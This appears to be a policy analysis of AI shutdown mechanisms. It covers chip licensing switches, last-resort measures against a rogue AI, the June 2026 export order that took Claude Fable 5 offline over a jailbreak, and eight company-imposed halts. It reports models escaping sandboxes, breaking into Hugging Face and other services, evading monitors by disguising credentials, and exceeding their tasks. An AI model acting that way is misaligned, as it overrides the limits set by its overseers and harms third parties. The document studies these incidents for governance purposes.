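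The paper criticises current proposals because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out the decision. This is a good criticism of H.R. 9917 in the paper's own scenario, because the mid-sized firm probably wouldn't earn enough for the bill to cover it, and the developer couldn't stop the agent if ordered to. The criticism is less fair when a large developer hosts its own model, because the bill would require the developer to keep the ability to switch the model off.

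Cutting power to the building would also shut down every other system in it. In a colocation centre, those systems could belong to a hospital or a payments company with no connection to the agent.

### Copies outside the order's reach

So far, officials have had a developer or a building to act against. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download. It can delete its download page and ask others to do the same, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and private networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

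Hardware requirements partly limit this problem. A small model can run on a laptop, but the largest ones need servers with several expensive chips, so many users rent access from a hosting company. An order to the main hosting companies could stop much ordinary use of a large open-weight model. It would probably stop a smaller share of the harm, because someone planning an attack would choose a host that the order didn't reach, or buy the machines.

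A thief could also copy weights that were meant to stay secret, or an agent could copy its own weights to another computer. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. They say that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. An agent that uses a developer's model over the internet is easier to move than the model itself, but it stops if the developer shuts off the model and the agent can't find another.

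American officials can't order a foreign host to shut down its machines. They would have to persuade its government, which would want to know where the attack came from. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as the U.S. National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the exercise, correctly attributing the attack emerged as key to shaping the international response. A mistake could lead the United States to accuse another government of an attack it hadn't launched, or to demand the shutdown of the wrong machines.

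### Switches built into chips

An off switch built into AI chips could in principle stop a model running from copied weights or on foreign hosts, because a large model needs specialised chips wherever it runs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses tracking AI chips and checking their location, which would help officials find the machines but would not shut them down.

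AI chips could be designed to need regular permission to keep working. The manufacturer or a public body would send each chip a digitally signed licence that expired after a set time, and would carry out a halt by refusing to renew it. A halt could take up to a week to work if licences lasted a week. Hour-long licences would make it much faster, but a fault in the licensing service could then also stop every chip within an hour.

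Chip-level shut-off is still a proposal. The Indian Express reports that changing chip designs without hurting performance could take years. Most chips already sold would lack the feature, so for some time a developer could avoid a shut-off by using older chips. Buyers abroad might also prefer a competitor's chips to ones that a foreign government could switch off.

Attackers could also seize the switch. The Indian Express notes that similar worries arose over kill switches and back doors in smartphones and internet equipment. Anyone who stole a licensing system's signing key could keep a dangerous AI running by renewing its licences. An attacker who took over the licensing service could stop chips that hospitals and banks depended on. Requiring several organisations to approve each halt would make an attack harder but would also slow a genuine halt. This is one reason to limit the switch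 to chips in large data centres and to test it on a few of them first.

### Measures of last resort

If an AI had spread around the world, officials might consider measures that affected everyone's computers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and quickly. He assumed that the AI imminently threatened human well-being on a broad scale and the survival of the U.S. government.

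One measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. The pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the continental United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Many computers might still survive. A windowless building with metal siding, for example, reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. The pulse might wreck the power grid while sparing the AI's computers, leaving people less able to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the operation for the start of a war. Vermeer judges the measure highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

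Shutting down the internet is less destructive, but still does enormous damage to finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure. Vermeer considers three methods:

- The large networks at the core of the internet could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. Nearly all of the internet would become unreachable if they all did so at once, but most of them are probably outside the United States.
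- The organisations that run the internet's central address directory could turn it off. Nine of the 12 are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries, so this is probably the more practical option. Stored copies of the directory would keep many services working for about a day, and a capable AI could simply use numerical addresses.
- Governments could disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables that carry most traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but there are over 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private connections.

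An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and coordinate that work without the internet.

The last measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power it needed, while others would find and delete it. These tools are speculative and could escape control themselves, and the first kind would also take processing power from the computers' owners. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution, and that preventing such an emergency matters more than any of them.

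Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing now in resilience, so that an uncontrolled AI would have fewer systems to attack.

### What else stops with the model

Even a halt that works perfectly has a public cost, *C*. Customers had little time to prepare when Claude Fable 5 went offline in June. Firms that use a model for routine writing can give the work back to their staff if they still have enough people, but firms that have built customer service or software development around agents may have nobody ready to take over.

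In hospitals, the effect of a halt depends on what the model does. Doctors can type their own notes if a model stops drafting them, though they will see fewer patients. If the model sorts urgent referrals from routine ones, a halt could create a backlog that delays treatment for urgent patients. Power stations and water supplies should be the least exposed, because their operators have strong reasons to keep control systems that can run without an outside service. Companies may still depend on a model indirectly, through a supplier's product.

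The experts who spoke to ITPro recommended that companies list the models they use and what depends on each, make fallback plans for their most important work, and avoid relying on one provider. Many companies, however, seem unprepared even to stop their own agents, and Kiteworks found this problem to be more common than it had predicted. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategies as AI spreads through economic and technical systems.

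Switching to another company's model is the most obvious fallback, but rivals may not have enough spare capacity. Suppose the halted developer handled 40% of all AI work and its rivals could each increase their output by a tenth. Together they could take on work equal to 6% of the original total, which is 15% of the work that had stopped. An order covering several developers would leave even less spare capacity for their customers.

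If a hospital's software can switch to another model within seconds, a halt does less harm to patients, so *C* is lower. But a dangerous agent with the same kind of harness can switch just as easily, which lowers *e*. Defenders may also need the halted model if they are using it to find and repair the damage.

### How much of the harm a halt can prevent

A rough estimate of *e* is the product of three shares: the share of the harm still to come when the halt takes effect, the share of that remaining harm that involves copies the halt can reach, and the share of the harm involving those copies that ends when they stop. The figures below are guesses meant to show how the shares combine.

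| System | Harm still to come | Involves reachable copies | Ends when they stop | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by its developer | 90% | 100% | 95% | 0.86 |
| Copied or open weights | 80% | 40% | 90% | 0.29 |
| Dispersed agent | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.03 |

For a hosted model, *e* can reasonably be close to 1 if someone notices the problem early and no copies have escaped. If four-fifths of the harm has already happened, *e* falls to 0.19, even if the switch works well.

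For copied weights, *e* depends mainly on how much of the dangerous use runs on machines officials can reach. It could be higher than the table's figure for a very large model that only a few data centres can run, and close to zero for one that fits on a laptop. For a dispersed agent that can change both its model and its location, any figure much above zero is hard to justify. With the $10 billion of harm and $595 million total cost used earlier, halting would be worthwhile above a 7% chance of an emergency for the hosted model and above 21% for the copied weights. For the dispersed agent, it would not be worthwhile even if an emergency were certain.

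## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic controlled access to the models, so they were the easiest kind of system to stop. But officials never published the evidence behind the order or the standard the models had to meet to return.

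### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners, who used it for defensive security work.

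On Thursday evening Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic left both models running.

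The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

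*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. This is one of the few public timings of a halt, but it doesn't show how much of the delay was technical and how much was spent deciding what to do.

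Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

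Published accounts disagree on whether the episode lasted 18 or 19 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives 18 days, which is how long the legal controls lasted, from 12 to 30 June. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* gives 19 days for the whole dispute, which matches the time until users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

### Using an export licence as an off switch

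Export controls normally bar companies from sending certain goods or technical information abroad without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them for the Commerce Department, can impose a new licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had often used these letters more narrowly, to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

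Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In the letter, he threatened criminal and civil penalties, explained how to apply for a licence and set no end date.

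Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Those departments do review ordinary licence applications. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had already asked in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control.

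Lawyers also disputed whether using a hosted model is an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology, because BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 put remote use of cloud software outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

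The government had arguments too. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, which includes frontier models. A foreign laboratory could also ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Access to the answers would then give away part of the technology.

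In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible and suggested another basis for it. An answer from the model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to use a cyberattack tool. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block them. The order's legality would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

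No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane was Legion's law firm, so its criticisms of the order come from an interested party.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei's refusal.

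*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also recounts a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Kessler later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

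Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and said the flaws were minor and already known. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, at least eight, could write the same demonstration.

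Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it did get some outside support. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Reproducing Amazon's results on weaker models doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because the same technique might also have unlocked more dangerous abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market matched Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no such abilities, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyberattacks, despite thousands of hours of trying.

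Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI when members of Congress asked who assessed the models. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view correctly, the government's own experts considered the safeguards strong while the order treated them as inadequate, though the experts may have reached that view only after the order.

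The disagreement about other models matters because *e*, the share of the harm that the halt could prevent, depends on which side is right. It could have been high if the danger was unique to these two models. But if an attacker could get the same help from Kimi, *e* was close to zero and the halt wasn't worth its cost, even if the danger was real.

### What it cost

The order was very easy for the government to issue. Officials acted within about a day of Amazon's call, without a hearing, a published finding or approval from other departments. The difficulties came later, too late to make anyone reconsider sending the letter. Officials had to negotiate for more than two weeks, respond to a lawsuit and face questions from both parties in Congress. In August five Democratic senators demanded to know what standards and legal powers the administration would use in future.

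The shutdown affected many people, but probably did little harm to most of them. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. But few users could have come to depend on it in three days, and they could switch to Opus 4.8, as suggested in the error message in Willison's log.

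Legion, one of the more exposed customers, claimed that every day of the order disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated process that might call the models, and to check which foreign employees could reach them. The halt also took Mythos 5 away from the security teams that were using it for defence, even though the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks.

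Allied politicians were alarmed at how easily Washington could cut them off. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI over lunch at the G7 summit that an American ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage American AI companies and the economies that relied on them. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others could unplug any infrastructure they controlled.

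Maldonado calls the order a gift to Chinese developers of open-weight models, which no American official can withdraw. Some evidence suggests that customers like these models. National Law Review says that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. But it doesn't compare usage before and after the order, and Chinese models are also cheaper, so the figure can't show that the order drove anyone away.

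Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. Eighteen days at that rate would be $1.6 billion. The actual loss was probably a small part of this, since every other model stayed on sale. However, revenue was growing, so June's daily figure may have been higher than the average.

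The prospect of further halts may have mattered more than the lost sales. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks before the order. After the order, the forecasting firm FutureSearch cut the low end of its forecast for the company's post-listing value from $750 billion to $627 billion. Its median forecast rose slightly for an unrelated reason. This is one forecaster's judgement, but the $123 billion cut is far larger than any plausible loss of sales in June. The developer's loss from a halt therefore depends heavily on whether investors expect another.

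### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so some of the disruption to users continued after the halt ended.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and set aside computing power for government research.

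Mythos 5 came back on narrower terms. Maldonado says that roughly 100 vetted American institutions regained access, and National Law Review reported in July that access was still limited to approved institutions. Maldonado argues that this arrangement proves officials had milder options from the start, such as giving Anthropic a fixed period to fix the flaw or restricting only the ability to write exploits, and escalating if that failed. Sacks would presumably answer that officials did ask for a fix first. But neither side has published a record of what the government told Anthropic that Friday or how long it allowed for a repair, so it's hard to say how real a chance Anthropic had to fix the flaw.

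The condition for lifting the controls remains unclear. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick attributed his decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He didn't say how large those risks had been or how small they had to become. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the U.S. government publishes its rules. The letter of 30 June reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but Spencer Fane found no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

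Outsiders could therefore only guess when the halt would end. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the two sides would reconcile within 48 hours, while FutureSearch's median forecast was 22 July. A hospital deciding whether to wait for Fable 5 or rebuild its software around another model would have made very different plans depending on which forecast it used.

Anthropic has proposed a way to make such decisions more predictable. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on added capability. Officials could use a published score to decide when to order a halt, but they would need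 to check the ratings independently, because the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to.

### What other developers could learn from it

The order showed that the government is willing to stop a popular product from one of the country's leading AI companies, even when doing so disrupts users and allies. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not cross the White House.

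It is much less clear what a developer should do to avoid the same treatment. If officials acted because of the jailbreak, every developer is at risk, since Anthropic says all safeguards in the industry are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If they acted because Amodei refused to withdraw the model, the lesson is to obey informal requests quickly, however good the safeguards are.

Political hostility is another possible explanation. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was a legal campaign against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

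Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could have a worse effect by discouraging developers from being transparent with the government, and Maldonado made a similar argument. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times in advance and had worked with government testers for weeks, but this didn't protect it from the order. The damaging report came from a business partner, so other developers might give their partners less access for testing or restrict what those partners may pass on.

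The behaviour that outsiders can see suggests the opposite. OpenAI showed officials what its GPT-5.6 models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners on 26 June. Anthropic expanded its cooperation with government testers and invited outside researchers to report new jailbreaks. In July OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, although this would have been hard to hide once the victim had noticed.

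This is good evidence that developers became more deferential, but weaker evidence that they became more candid, because a company can hand over a model for testing without mentioning the weaknesses that worry its own engineers. If developers started keeping such weaknesses to themselves, the public would see little sign of it, so the critics could be right even though formal cooperation increased.

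Officials have since used the June order as a warning. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in Trump's executive order of 2 June. That process was supposed to be voluntary, and the executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration had until 1 August to decide which models the process would cover, but Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that the deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework. Developers therefore faced a threat of enforcement before they knew exactly which models the process covered.

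Anthropic evidently takes the threat of another halt seriously. Its share prospectus warned investors that similar restrictions could return, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Companies list many unlikely dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the prospectus also warned that the company's stance on AI safety could itself bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. This second warning is more revealing, because it suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect being careful to spare it.

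BIS can act quickly without this much secrecy. On 19 November it published a rule restricting exports of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule took effect the same day and is open for public comment until 18 January 2027. The rule doesn't cover access to AI models, but it sets a numerical threshold that companies can check for themselves.

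## Halts that AI companies imposed on themselves

AI companies had been promising to halt their own dangerous work for almost three years before the Commerce Department's order. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least eight such halts. Most followed something a model had done, although the promises had mainly concerned models' possible capabilities.

### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which set levels of dangerous capability and rules for each level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had no legal force. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable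 risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

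The argument for this is that a pause achieves little if a rival builds the same dangerous system a few months later. In the earlier example, a company that counted everyone's losses would halt its own system only if the chance of an emergency was at least 26%. If a rival would cause half of the $10 billion harm anyway, the halt prevents only half as much harm, and the threshold rises to 52%. If a rival would cause three-quarters of it, the company wouldn't halt even if it were certain of an emergency.

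This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it also means the pledge was weakest in a close race, when the public would need it most. Anthropic itself would have had to judge whether the trigger had occurred and then bear the loss, and it could rewrite the rule at any time. A regulator that would rather not carry out its threat has the same time-inconsistency problem, but a legislature can at least bind the regulator.

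Anthropic still expects to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably do so too, according to a company statement quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI disclosed one halt on 20 July, after it was over. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often looked for a way round it, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one evaluation, it was told to share its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website.

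OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Staff had been using the model again for several weeks by the time the public heard about it.

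The next day OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A swarm of agents taking a cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet and also attacked four other services, which Fortune (2026) doesn't name. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume.

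On 7 August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Astra was an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was testing Astra and could no longer rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model could attack many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The partial pause arguably met that commitment, but OpenAI had set the security requirements itself. By 18 August it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

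That day OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI gave no dollar figure for its losses, but it estimated that the new monitoring would increase the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

OpenAI also introduced a standing rule for future halts. If the monitor reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes a halt easier to call, because nobody has to prove that there is an emergency first.

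Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's broadest halt began around 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut the environments off from the internet and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's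 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It seems to have announced this only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of the improvement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

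On 28 September, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

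| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Stated cost | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Model evaded restrictions | Internal use of one model | Not stated | None | New safeguards missed only minor misbehaviour in replays |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face break-in | Research runs able to execute code or reach the internet | Varied by workload | "Great cost and delays" from the security work | Each workload meets new controls |
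| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra possibly at Critical level | Astra work below the new standard | Varied; much of it still paused on 18 August | Part of the same security work | Workload meets the new standard |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Break-in and Astra's test results | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Part of the same security work | Safer environments, wider monitoring and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
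| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Break-ins during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | – | – |
| OpenAI, September | Model gained internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | – | Escape tests, repairs and no internet access |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | – | – |
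| Anthropic, 30 November | No incident | Pretraining of next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining | "Costly delays" | Enough progress on safety and security |

Five of the eight halts followed misbehaviour, so they could prevent only a repeat. The other three were OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, the shelving of GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's delay in November.

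Most of the halts were also partial. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products. None of the eight halts withdrew a model that the public was already using, so they had almost no effect on the public. In June, when halting meant withdrawing Claude Fable 5 from the market, Anthropic turned down the government's informal request and waited for a formal order.

These halts are short compared with most industrial shutdowns, but delays matter more in AI. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it, and an 11-day pause about an eighth.

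### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have applied?

The bill before the U.S. Congress would let officials order a halt only after a "covered incident", which excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in at Hugging Face may not qualify as a covered incident.

The incident would not meet any of the bill's harm thresholds. Nobody died, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls the economic damage minimal, so it almost certainly falls below the $100 million threshold. But the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Unless the bill's testing exclusion applies, this fits its definition of a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend.

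OpenAI could argue that the agents' activity counts as "other structured testing" under the bill, because they were taking a test throughout, even if it went wrong. The bill defines red-teaming but doesn't define "other structured testing", which must cover something that red-teaming doesn't. A court might therefore decide that it covers evaluations with poor containment.

The government could reply that the exclusion covers only what happens inside the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were neither controlled nor simulated. Representative Ted Lieu cited the break-in when he presented the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), so he presumably thought the bill would cover similar incidents. However, his office's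 draft is dated eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

The government's reading of the exclusion makes more sense. Developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown, but that is no reason to protect them when the behaviour reaches other people's computers. Still, an official who expected to defend an order in court would have reason to hesitate. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test.

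The other cases also give uneven results:

- OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. This looks like concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and it would count if it happened in ordinary internal use instead of an evaluation.
- Claude's break-ins raise the same question about testing as Hugging Face. There is also a second doubt, because a model told to hack a practice target may have been pursuing the intended goal against the wrong victim.
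- The September escape probably counts as loss of control, since training isn't testing.
- Astra's test results, GPT-6.1's behaviour in internal tests and Anthropic's delay in November wouldn't count, because nothing had happened outside a test.

So a brief and apparently harmless escape from a training run may qualify more easily than an attack on five services. The bill's revenue test could still exclude the September model, because OpenAI hadn't released it. Claude's break-ins might meet that test more easily, since Anthropic was already selling at least one of the models involved.

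The September pause also followed reports about agents on U.S. government websites. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that agents collecting data there went beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. If this happened during ordinary work, it would be one of the clearer examples of loss of control, even if it caused no damage.

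### Did the companies need pushing?

No government order preceded any of the eight halts, which supports the view that companies will stop dangerous work without being forced to. The halt disclosed on 20 July is some of the best evidence for this. OpenAI withdrew and restored the model before the break-in at Hugging Face, and before outsiders knew anything was wrong. But only a limited group of staff had been using the model, so OpenAI probably gave up little by halting it.

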